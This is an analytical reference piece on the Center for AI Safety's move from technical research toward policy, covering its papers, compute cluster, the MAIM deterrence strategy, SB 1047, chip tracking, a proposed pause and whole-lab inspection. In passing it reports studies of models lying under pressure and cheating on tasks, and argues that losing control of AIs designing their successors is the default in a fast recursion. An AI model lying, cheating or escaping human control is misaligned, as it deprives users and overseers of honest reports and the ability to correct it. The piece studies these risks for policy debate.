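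CAIS kept publishing technical papers, with six in 2023, six in 2024 and eight in 2025. It published only three in the first nine months of 2026, about half the pace of the year before. The slowdown might be the beginning of a decline, or just the uneven timing of a small group's projects. The latest paper, CheatBench, came out seven weeks before Hendrycks called for a pause.

There is some evidence that CAIS turned from methods to measurement. Five of the 14 papers in those two classes from 2022 to 2024 were mainly about methods, compared with two of 12 from 2025 on. Four of the papers classed as measurement also introduced a method. If they are counted as methods papers, the figures become seven of 14 and four of 12, so the share still falls. But the numbers are small. If two of the measurement papers since 2025 had been methods papers instead, the original shares would have been almost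 equal. Measurement was also the larger class before 2025, so CAIS did not abandon a program that had consisted mostly of inventing safeguards.

The change in what CAIS measures is clearer. It labels three of its 2025 papers "capability benchmarks", meaning tests of what a model can do. No earlier paper on the list has that label. One of the three is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in many fields. *A Definition of AGI*, from the same year, also scores models on their abilities.

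The Center for AI Safety's decision to run more capability tests is weak evidence that its leaders had shortened their timelines. An organization that wanted to know how close AGI was would build tests like these, but so would one trying to persuade legislators that AI is advancing. In its review of 2024, CAIS argued that tracking models beyond undergraduate level would be vital for overseeing them. Its partners may also have influenced the decision. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, is also an author of Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index.

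The claim that CAIS left alignment research also assumes that it once did much of it, but the subject labels on its technical papers suggest it did not. No paper is labeled "alignment". The most common label is "robustness", which appears on eight of the 25 papers since 2022, and seven of those eight are from 2023 and 2024. Several later papers are about whether models lie under pressure, hold values of their own or cheat on assigned work, and these questions are closer to alignment than much of the earlier work. Measuring dishonesty does not fix it, but CAIS would be unlikely to choose these subjects if it had stopped caring about alignment.

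The list has its own biases, since CAIS decides what goes on it and many papers have authors from universities and companies. It shows which projects CAIS took part in, but not how many hours its staff spent on each.

### The cluster and the courses

The clearest cut was to the computing cluster. In 2023 it had 256 A100s, a type of Nvidia processor widely used to train AI models, and served about 200 researchers. CAIS counted 32 papers from the cluster by November 2023 and another 77 in 2024. Papers appear months after the experiments, so some of the 2024 papers came from access that researchers had received the year before.

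A copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* saved in April 2025 still listed 256 processors. By then CAIS had stopped taking new applications, according to its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, which mentions "limited capacity". The current cluster page lists 80 processors, a cut of more than two-thirds. The remaining chips are a model Nvidia launched in 2020, so they are less suited to experiments on the largest recent systems than they were in 2023.

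At the 2023 cost of about $11,000 a year per processor, removing 176 processors would save roughly $1.9 million a year, four-fifths of what the Action Fund spent in 2024. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because the price has probably changed and nothing in the accounts connects the saving to lobbying. CAIS had total assets of $12.6 million at the end of 2024, equal to about 21 months of spending, so it was not short of money overall shortly before the cut. It may have lost a gift meant for the cluster, or decided that researchers could now get computing power elsewhere.

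Several other programs for researchers have ended or faded. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* lists the Philosophy Fellowship as a past project. The center's current overview of its work doesn't mention the technical course in machine-learning safety, which trained 291 students in 2023, or the student scholarships. Its workshop at the NeurIPS conference drew 51 papers in 2024, down from more than 140 in 2022, though the 2024 workshop covered only the safety of AI agents.

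The Center for AI Safety still teaches, but to a different audience. *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, an online course based on the textbook, had 240 participants in 2024 and requires no technical background. The center has since added an introductory course with Coursera, an online teaching company. Both courses cover how society can govern AI as well as how the technology works. They can reach far more people than a fellowship for a dozen philosophers, but fewer of those people are likely to become safety researchers.

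Even field-building had begun to include state strategy before 2025. In 2023 CAIS brought together 25 legal scholars and policy researchers in a group on AI safety and law. In August 2024 it held a workshop on controlling and securing AI chips, where 14 of the 20 participants were professors who specialize in hardware security. Such work is both technical research and state strategy, and budget lines and lists of papers don't separate the two.

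The overview page does not reliably show which projects are active. It still advertises SafeBench, a competition CAIS set up in 2024, and lists the 2023 extinction statement as a field-building project. An annual report would normally give a fuller account, but in June 2026 the CAIS website linked to impact reports for 2023 and 2024 and not to one for 2025.

### Moved, added or turned

The figures for 2023 and 2024 best support the view that CAIS took on political work while continuing its research. The Action Fund had its own money and staff, the cluster's output more than doubled, and technical papers appeared at a steady rate. CAIS was also spending millions of dollars on other people's research when the Action Fund was founded, which counts against the view that the founding marked a loss of faith in research.

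CAIS's research changed from 2025 in ways that partly fit the third history. Tests outnumbered methods by a wider margin than before, and CAIS cut its support for outside researchers while its own staff kept publishing. An organization that expected advanced AI soon might well make those cuts, but CAIS also launched a beginners' course, which such an organization would have less reason to do.

CAIS may still have moved people or money from research to politics. The smaller cluster is the main sign of this, but the available accounts stop at the end of 2024. That was two months before *Superintelligence Strategy*, 18 months before CAIS opened the Frontier Security Institute in Washington, and nearly two years before Hendrycks called for a pause.

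## What the 2025 strategy paper assumes about time and control

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the March 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is the fullest account of the approach CAIS was moving toward. It gives no date for superintelligence and no overall assessment of alignment research, but its proposals depend on assumptions about how long governments have to act, how quickly AI could improve, and which systems people can control.

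### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

The best-known part of the strategy is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a country that builds superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. If it keeps control, it could overpower them, perhaps by designing missile defenses that make their nuclear weapons useless. If it loses control, the system endangers everyone. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a country that expects sabotage may decide not to try.

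Six months after the paper, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a CAIS researcher, answered its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that sabotage would work because the data centers that train leading models are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years.

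A rival would escalate in steps. It might start with spying, move on to cyberattacks, then disable the power plant that supplies a data center, and launch missiles only as a last resort. The paper therefore recommends building data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one doesn't black out a city. The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate afterward. Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear program.

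Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors, whom threats may not deter. Its main tool is compute security, which would have governments record who owns each high-end chip and monitor shipments. This is modeled on the control of nuclear material, where inspectors can track uranium but not everyone who understands how a bomb works. AI chips are also physical objects, and Hendrycks estimates that they cost more than $30,000 each. He thinks the United States and China could cooperate on this because neither gains if terrorists acquire an AI with the skills of an expert virologist. Companies would also be asked to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to block requests for help with weapons.

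Competitiveness covers military uses of AI, domestic chip manufacturing, legal rules for AI agents, and policies to limit the disruption from automation. The main reason for domestic manufacturing is that the supply chain for advanced chips ends in Taiwan. Hendrycks has cited forecasts of a 20% or greater chance that China invades the island this decade.

The argument for deterrence doesn't depend on alignment being hard. A country that had solved alignment could still use superintelligence against its rivals, who might fear that country more because its weapons would work as intended. Someone can therefore support MAIM without having lost any faith in alignment research.

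### How many years the proposals need

The paper's abstract describes a strategy for "the years ahead", which could mean three years or 20. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the leading AI companies expected superintelligence soon. He thought they might be wrong but that governments should take the possibility seriously anyway. A government can plan for superintelligence without predicting the year it will arrive, as it does for a pandemic.

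Some of the strategy could begin at once. States can already spy on data centers and attack them, and Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty. The measures meant to keep deterrence from turning into war would take longer. Rivals would have to agree on which actions justify which responses, officials would have to build a system for tracking chips, and manufacturers would need years to build new plants.

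The constant-rate model used earlier to compare research with state work gives the chance that a measure is ready before dangerous AI arrives:

| Median arrival of dangerous AI | Measure that takes 1 year | Measure that takes 3 years | Measure that takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 71% | 35% | 18% |
| 5 years | 87% | 66% | 50% |
| 10 years | 93% | 81% | 71% |
| 20 years | 97% | 90% | 84% |

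*The lead times are illustrations.*

For someone with a two-year median, most of the slower measures would come too late. The strategy fits a median of five years or more better, but only loosely, because an 18% chance of being ready may be worth paying for if the danger is great enough, and a domestic chip plant would be useful in a crisis over Taiwan whether or not superintelligence was near. Hendrycks and Khoja hoped that MAIM would hold off a dangerous race "for some years", until states could move to an arrangement that was easier to verify, so they were planning for a danger that would last years.

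The paper's position on security gives a hint of how far ahead Hendrycks was looking. It recommends protecting AI companies against terrorists but not against a superpower's intelligence services. On a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he explained that security against a superpower would be very difficult and "would take many years". He added that companies might have to dismiss their Chinese researchers, put everyone else through security clearance, and worry about flaws in every employee's phone.

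Someone who expected superintelligence in 2050 would be unlikely to object to a project because it took many years, so the remark suggests that Hendrycks expected it sooner. But his other objections would hold whatever the date. He thought that such security would make American companies less competitive and that secrecy would make rivals more nervous. He cited the Open Skies Treaty, which let states inspect one another's territory from the air, as a case where less secrecy had made a rivalry safer.

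Interviewer Kevin Frazier asked Hendrycks why he and his co-authors had published when they did. Hendrycks said that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were improving so quickly that AI might become much more prominent by the middle of 2025. He wanted officials to have a plan "lying around" when it did. He also said that China had nearly caught up with the United States. This weakened the case for the leading alternative, an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first and dictate terms to everyone else.

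Advances in reasoning models may have shortened Hendrycks's timelines and so led to the change of strategy. He said in the same interview that AGI was possible within the next few years. But China's progress would have been a reason to write the paper even if his timelines had not changed. His wish to have a plan ready also had to do with officials' attention, which can rise or fall even if the expected date of superintelligence stays the same.

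### The speed of an intelligence recursion

The paper is more specific about how fast AI might improve once it can do research by itself. It uses the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. How long a recursion takes to produce superintelligence is a separate question from when it begins. Someone might expect one to begin in 2040 and finish within a month, or to begin in 2028 and take five years.

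The paper's example starts with one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Its developer makes 10,000 copies, which together do the work of a million human researchers. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks guessed that OpenAI had about 200 researchers. By that estimate, the copies would give the company about 5,000 times as much research labor as before.

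"Superintelligence Strategy" doesn't assume that progress would speed up 5,000 times, because experiments would still need computing time and thousands of researchers might have to wait for the same chips. It points out that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into one year.

At such a pace, a small lead soon becomes a large one. If an American company begins a recursion three months before its Chinese competitor, it will have made two and a half years' worth of progress by the time the competitor begins. Hendrycks and Khoja made this argument in reply to Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), who had doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage while the two were only months apart.

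Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that deterrence needs a recursion that is neither too fast nor too slow. Rivals may not notice a recursion that is too fast until it is over. If it is too slow, they may keep up by copying or stealing the leader's work, so nobody gains enough of an advantage to justify an attack. Delaney thought a recursion lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

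David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, in which case threatening to attack once it began would be useless. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that in most projections it would take months to years.

The tenfold example is closer to the paper's estimate. If superintelligence is ten years of ordinary progress beyond the first AI that can do research alone, a tenfold speedup would produce it in a year. Producing it in two weeks would take a 260-fold speedup. But this calculation assumes a constant pace. If each generation of AI is better at research than the one before it, the last few years' worth of progress could take much less time than the first few.

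Hendrycks and Khoja's fallback, in case Abecassis was right, was for states to agree to intervene earlier, before research was fully autonomous, and to use inspections to check that nobody had gone further. This would make the slower parts of the strategy more urgent, because inspectors would need access before the recursion began and couldn't negotiate it in two weeks. Someone who expects a very fast recursion therefore has reason to start work on verification early, even if they think the recursion is 15 years away.

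### Tame problems, wicked problems and control

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that AI risk is "not primarily a technical challenge". Their claim rests on a distinction between tame and wicked problems, terms that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber popularized in the 1970s. Without that distinction, the claim might seem to dismiss alignment research. A tame problem, such as proving a theorem, can be extremely hard, but people agree on what a solution would look like and can check whether they have one. A wicked problem, such as reducing crime in a city, has no final solution. People disagree about what would count as success, and each attempt to solve the problem changes it.

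A table in the paper separates the tame technical subproblems of AI safety from its wicked problems. The contrast looks like this in practice:

| | Tame technical subproblem | Wicked problem |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Getting a model to state what it believes when someone pressures it to lie | Deciding how much risk to accept to stay ahead of a rival |
| What counts as success | A score on a test that others can repeat | People disagree, and their answers change as rivals act |
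| After a failed attempt | Researchers retrain the model and test it again | The rival has already reacted, so nobody faces the same choice again |

*The examples are this reference's own.*

CAIS was working on the example in the middle column at the time. The newsletter that announced the strategy paper also introduced MASK, an honesty test that CAIS built with Scale AI. Researchers first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then put it in a situation that rewards a false answer. None of the 30 models tested stayed honest in more than half of the cases, and larger models had more factual knowledge but were no more honest. Telling the models to be honest helped slightly, and altering their internal workings helped more but didn't solve the problem. CAIS said the results revealed a major gap in efforts to align AI.

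The strategy paper nevertheless holds that people can reasonably control today's individual AI systems. Control here must mean less than alignment, since a company can still retrain, restrict or shut down a chatbot that lies to its users. In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks said that safeguards against helping with biological weapons were "pretty easy" to add and that testing for such misuse took about a week. He was then advising xAI, one of the companies that would have to do this work, so he had experience of it but also a reason to call it manageable.

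Hendrycks and his co-authors were far more pessimistic about a recursion at full speed, where they considered losing control "highly likely and the default". AIs would have broad freedom to design their successors, and people would have little time to check the results. Suppose two countries are each running a recursion at ten times the normal pace. If one country stops for a month to test its latest model, the other gains ten months' worth of progress. Better tests would help, but each country would still be under pressure to skip them. This is largely why Hendrycks and his co-authors regarded controlling a recursion as more than a technical problem.

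Their pessimism depends on how people run the recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja suggested aiming threats of sabotage at especially risky methods so that developers would choose less risky ones. Hendrycks told Frazier that countries might accept an attempt at superintelligence if several of them took part and shared the benefits, though he expected this to be "much later on". He would have had little reason to raise that possibility if he thought nobody could ever control superintelligence.

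The paper concerns the chance of losing control if a recursion runs at full speed. Suppose this chance is 90%. Someone who thinks such a recursion is 80% likely would then put the overall chance of losing control this way at 72%. If deterrence cuts the probability of a recursion to 20%, the overall chance falls to 18%, even without progress in alignment. Alignment research could also lower the overall chance by reducing the 90% figure.

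Hendrycks and Khoja, however, called a recursion the most plausible route to AI dominance and wrote that most leading AI companies were planning one. If they are right, current methods of control may fail at the stage that matters most. The paper is therefore good evidence that Hendrycks did not trust alignment research to make a full-speed race safe, but much weaker evidence of what he thought it could achieve if governments slowed the race.

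### How much time deterrence might buy

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, a policy research organization, questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. They pointed out that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as it would if rivals destroyed the project, so it might as well carry on and hope to escape attack. They also warned that poor intelligence could lead a country to strike too early.

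Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that mistaken attacks were possible but thought any race to superintelligence would carry that risk. They also said that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence, because a determined rival would have to spend money protecting its data centers, leaving less for research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This claim is more modest than the original paper's. Deterrence becomes partly a way to slow a rival down and steer it towards safer methods, so its value depends on what people do with the extra time.

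Delaney estimated the chance of a delay at about 25% by multiplying the probabilities of three steps, with the United States in the lead and China threatening sabotage. He put the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70%. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that set American AI back by at least six months. He also gave a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war.

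A six-month delay would help alignment research only modestly. In the constant-rate model, it raises a project's chance of finishing in time by 19% if the median arrival of dangerous AI is two years away, and by 7% if it is five. Weighted by Delaney's 25% probability, the average gains are about 5% and 2%. Six months is his minimum, and he thought the delay could be much longer, so the gains may be larger. Even so, a director who mainly wanted more time for researchers would need to expect short timelines or hope for a much longer delay.

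Delaney also showed how the case for deterrence depends on alignment. He compared a successful slowdown with an American race to superintelligence:

value of a slowdown = P(alignment solved with more time) × value of a future shared with China

value of a race = P(alignment solved without it) × value of a future led by the United States

A slowdown also carries some risk of nuclear war. Suppose that risk is 10%, and that solving alignment is worth 1 whether it follows a slowdown or a race, while nuclear war or failed alignment is worth 0. If extra time raises the chance of solving alignment from 20% to 50%, the slowdown is worth 0.45 and the race 0.20. If it raises the chance only from 80% to 85%, the slowdown is worth 0.77 and the race 0.80. If alignment is impossible either way, both are worth 0. On these grounds, people who think alignment is unlikely in a race but much more likely with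 time have the most reason to support MAIM. Someone who fears domination by a rival could support MAIM without any view on alignment.

RAND researchers have since proposed ways to reduce the danger without threats of sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests that states restrain themselves, reassure one another and become more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that belief in a lasting first-mover advantage is driving the race to AGI. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, partly to deter conflict. If a country could come second and stay secure, it would have less reason to attack the leader. But resilience would not protect it against a superintelligence that nobody controls, which Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a full-speed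 recursion to produce by default.

### Whose beliefs the paper expresses

Of the three authors, only Hendrycks worked for CAIS. All three had to agree to the text, so any of them might have left out a forecast or accepted a passage to satisfy the others. For example, the sections on military AI and chip manufacturing could reflect the priorities of Hendrycks's co-authors more than his own.

The September 2025 essay by Hendrycks and Khoja, who both worked at CAIS, helps to separate Hendrycks's views from those of his co-authors on the strategy paper. The essay repeats the paper's claims about recursion, loss of control and sabotage, so those claims can safely count as his own. When Khoja shared the essay, he said it perhaps made a better case for deterrence than the original paper had.

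The paper was also meant to persuade officials. Varun Krovi called it "a call to action" in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* and urged policymakers to adopt the strategy. Writers with that aim have reason to stress China and nuclear weapons, which security officials already worry about, and to avoid forecasting a date that might soon prove wrong. The lack of a forecast is therefore only weak evidence that Hendrycks had no firm expectation about timing, and the limited space for alignment is only weak evidence that he thought it unimportant.

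The recommendations that the paper's intended readers would dislike are better evidence of what Hendrycks believed. The paper advised leaving American AI companies open to Chinese spies and giving up the idea of an American Manhattan Project, advice few security officials would welcome. It also rejected a voluntary moratorium on AI development as unworkable, 20 months before he called for an indefinite pause.

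Hendrycks was blunter in the interview with Frazier and colleagues two weeks after the paper came out. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 50%, down from 80% some years earlier. The first change he mentioned was that there was now "more of a strategy". He expected most of the reduction in risk to come from relations between the United States, China and Russia. He said safety research published by AI companies made little difference, because competition forced them to spend nearly all their effort on the race.

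By March 2025, Hendrycks seems to have been close to believing that state work was more effective than research. If so, his move into strategy is weak evidence of when he expected superintelligence, since in the earlier model someone with that belief chooses state work on any timeline, as long as state work is quicker. The model doesn't fit exactly, because he was comparing the total effect of geopolitics with that of company research, not the value of one more team at CAIS. He might have thought diplomacy mattered far more overall and still believed that a small group of machine-learning researchers could do the most good by building better safety tests.

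## The laws, chip controls and pause it campaigned for

In 2024 the Action Fund wanted AI companies to write safety plans and then keep building, but in November 2026 Hendrycks wanted them to stop their largest projects. The dates attached to these requests and the reasons CAIS's people gave for them are some evidence of how soon they expected trouble, although the earlier proposals would have made sense on almost any timeline.

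### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Action Fund was one of its three sponsors, along with Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organization. In California, sponsors are outside groups that help write a bill and then campaign for it. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. No publicly known model had used that much computing power, so the rules were meant for the next generation of models.

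Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and build a way to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. The bill would also have required outside audits, given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state and protected employees who reported dangers.

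Most of these duties would have begun in January 2025 and the audits in January 2026. In the constant-rate model used earlier, someone with a two-year median when Wiener introduced the bill would have given the first duties a 73% chance of starting before dangerous AI arrived, and the audits a 52% chance. With a ten-year median, the chances are 94% and 88%. Someone with either median could have supported the bill. Its drafters also planned for a new state board to update the definition of a covered model by 2027, so they expected the law to be useful for some years. The bill's opening findings warned that future AI might help people create weapons of mass destruction, but gave no date.

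Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but has no shutdown requirement or duty of reasonable care. The Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53, though the other two sponsors of SB 1047 did. By then CAIS had published its national security strategy, so the Action Fund may have preferred to focus on Washington.

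OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company Hendrycks was advising, supported it. So Hendrycks's later complaint that companies had blocked narrow rules for years has some basis, but it doesn't apply equally to every company, and the companies didn't block SB 53.

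### Tracking chips and blocking state laws

The Action Fund's main federal cause, compute security, depends on knowing where advanced chips go after their makers sell them. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a location check on advanced chips before export, starting within 180 days of enactment.

One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Smugglers can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but they can't make it seem closer unless they copy the secret key the chip uses to sign its messages.

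Six months is quick for a government measure, so location checks suit people with short timelines. But many supporters of chip controls simply want to keep the best hardware from China's armed forces and would want the checks even if AGI were 30 years away, so support for such a bill is weak evidence about timelines. The checks would also help governments, which can't limit training without knowing who has the chips, enforce a pause.

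The same month, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by a vote of 99 to 1. The ban would have ruled out a second SB 1047, so the Action Fund had good reason to oppose it whatever its leaders' timelines. Someone with a five-year median would have put the chance of dangerous AI arriving before the ban expired at 75%. Someone with a 20-year median would have put it at 29%, but might still have objected because states often try out rules that Congress later adopts.

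### From a toothless moratorium to an indefinite pause

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang dismissed a voluntary moratorium for two reasons. First, armed forces want some of the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking. Second, a treaty would be ineffective without verification, because each country would suspect the other of working in secret and would keep working too.

At the DealBook Summit 20 months later, Hendrycks described an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, according to *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Companies could still train narrow models, such as voice models or AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. They could also keep selling access to their existing models. Meanwhile, they would make those models more reliable and secure, close the gaps that let users evade safeguards, and help repair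 critical infrastructure.

This is less of a reversal than it appears. The strategy paper had rejected a voluntary international moratorium that nobody could verify. On stage, Hendrycks was asking for government intervention, and he had already suggested a way to verify it. He had changed his mind about what governments might agree to, and perhaps about how urgently they needed to agree.

His proposed pause on the largest training runs has the same weakness Newsom objected to in SB 1047, which is that a rule aimed at the largest models misses dangerous smaller ones. The exception for narrow models makes the pause easier to accept, since medical research could continue. But officials would have to decide what counts as narrow, and even a model built only to design proteins might help someone design a toxin.

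An "indefinite" pause has no fixed end date, but it need not be permanent. Someone who knew that alignment research needed three more years would probably ask for a three-year pause, so the word suggests that Hendrycks either didn't know how long the work would take or wanted the companies to show that their systems were safe before anyone set an end date. The work he proposed for the pause suggests that he still thought technical effort could make existing models safer.

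The request to pause now, rather than prepare to pause later, is better evidence about timelines. Suppose governments could impose the same pause either today or in a year. In the constant-rate model, the chance that dangerous AI arrives during that year is 3% for someone with a 20-year median, 13% for a five-year median and 29% for a two-year median. Someone with long timelines could use the year to work out the rules while the public benefited from better models, but waiting would be a large risk for someone with short timelines.

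The request for a pause suggests short timelines but doesn't show how short. Even a 3% chance of something that might cause human extinction could justify acting at once. Advocates may also ask now because politicians could lose interest within the year, or because they expect long negotiations before any pause.

### Surveillance and whole-lab inspection

Max Hodak, the Neuralink co-founder on the same panel, said that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The objection is serious because computers are everywhere, and if officials had to check all those that might be training a forbidden model, they could also read much of the other data on them.

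CAIS researchers had published one answer three months earlier. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) proposed "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would place human inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. They thanked Hendrycks for suggesting the premise. They mainly argued that people with enough access could monitor a slowdown now, without waiting years for research into monitoring devices that no government can cheat, though they wrote that such devices would be useful.

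The inspectors would have read-only access to a company's internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Choussat and Khoja said that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments, so a company could simply give the inspectors access. Inspectors would also work on site, question staff and examine the hardware. AI agents could search the huge volume of records for possible violations, which people would then investigate.

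This would let governments do more than limit the size of training runs. To prevent an intelligence recursion, inspectors could look first at the jobs using the most computing power and check whether AIs were designing their successors. Governments could limit how long AI agents worked without supervision and stop them from starting training runs by themselves. They could also set rules for post-training, when a company teaches a base model particular skills. A company might be allowed to train a model to resist misuse or do medical research, but not to make it better at general coding.

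Under this plan, officials would monitor perhaps a few thousand employees closely and everyone else only slightly. To find hidden projects, they would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips companies declared, then check satellite images and electricity use. Only a few firms make the most advanced chips, so officials would not have to search private homes or ordinary offices.

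That answers much of Hodak's objection to a pause of a few years, but less of it for an indefinite one. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. After ten years, a developer could reach the forbidden level with about a thousandth of the original hardware, and inspectors would have to watch much smaller facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from MIRI, would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. That would slow the improvement in methods, but governments would have to extend their surveillance to what researchers were studying.

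Verification also needs cooperation between rivals. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists human-led audits, tamper-resistant software records, checks built into hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. It says the audits require some access and trust. Choussat and Khoja thought self-interest could replace goodwill, because each country would want to be sure the other wasn't building something dangerous. If either refused, the other could fall back on export controls or sabotage.

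They argued that companies worried about trade secrets would lose little by letting inspectors see them, because foreign spies can probably steal those secrets already. American officials may not be persuaded, since a secret that China might steal is still worth more to them than one they have handed over, and inspectors would also learn how a company's people work together. The argument is consistent with the strategy paper, though, which had already advised against trying to protect AI companies from a superpower's spies.

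Choussat and Khoja estimated that joint inspection alone could hold back AI for many years, during which governments could develop better ways to verify the limits. They expected a shock such as mass unemployment or new weapons to create the political will, which they wrote "could rapidly appear". They didn't forecast when AGI would arrive. Their case for preparing early holds even if the shock is ten years away, because a government in a crisis will want a plan it can use at once.

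Some people who want slower progress still oppose a pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, published on the day of the panel, Leicht (2026) called it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position. He preferred "pacing", in which governments let AI advance faster or slower depending on whether society is coping, but he admitted that nobody had settled what it would mean in practice. A ban on training runs above a certain size is at least easier to write into law than pacing.

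### The break with AI companies

In 2026, the leading companies began asking for a slowdown, which complicates Hendrycks's account of them as the obstacle. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported that Anthropic called in June for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. On July 28, more than a thousand AI company employees asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, and Choussat and Khoja reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Digital Journal's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had publicly supported the call.

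CAIS complained that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its warnings. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the three charges in CAIS's announcement: that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages, that it had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

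A company can drop its promise to pause alone and still consistently ask for a pause that binds everyone. If it stops by itself, it loses customers to its rivals, while the danger remains. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* had described this problem in early 2026 as a "vicious cycle" in which weaker safety commitments speed up AI development, which encourages companies to weaken their commitments further. A rule that binds every company would break the cycle, and a well-meaning company should welcome it.

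The lobbying charge is therefore the most damaging, because it concerns what Anthropic did when it had a chance to bind everyone. A federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked in October. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He said some ideas, including those in Amodei's essay on pacing, were too new for the company to know whether they could become policy. Mowshowitz thought the draft asked for too little, even as a compromise.

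Anthropic's earlier record is better than the charge implies, since it came to favor SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53. The complaint suggests that CAIS wanted the 2026 frontier AI bills to be stricter than Anthropic did. But someone could want strict rules because they think danger is near or because they expect companies to exploit weak ones, so this is poor evidence about timelines.

Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, after a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. Anthropic also pointed to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards. CAIS says Anthropic weakened that policy,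 so the defense only partly answers the later charge.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced that it had "joined" the coalition behind the statement, but Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in its newsletter that CAIS had led the coalition. The signatories included Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and the founder of PauseAI, but also Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. People with such different views could all object to Anthropic's marketing, so a signature doesn't show when the signer expects superintelligence.

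Hendrycks (2026) had gone further in a September essay, *Suicidal Compassion*, arguing that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, and some count the well-being of AIs as equal to that of people. The essay blames what some people inside the companies want, whereas the earlier newsletter had blamed competition for the weakening of safety commitments.

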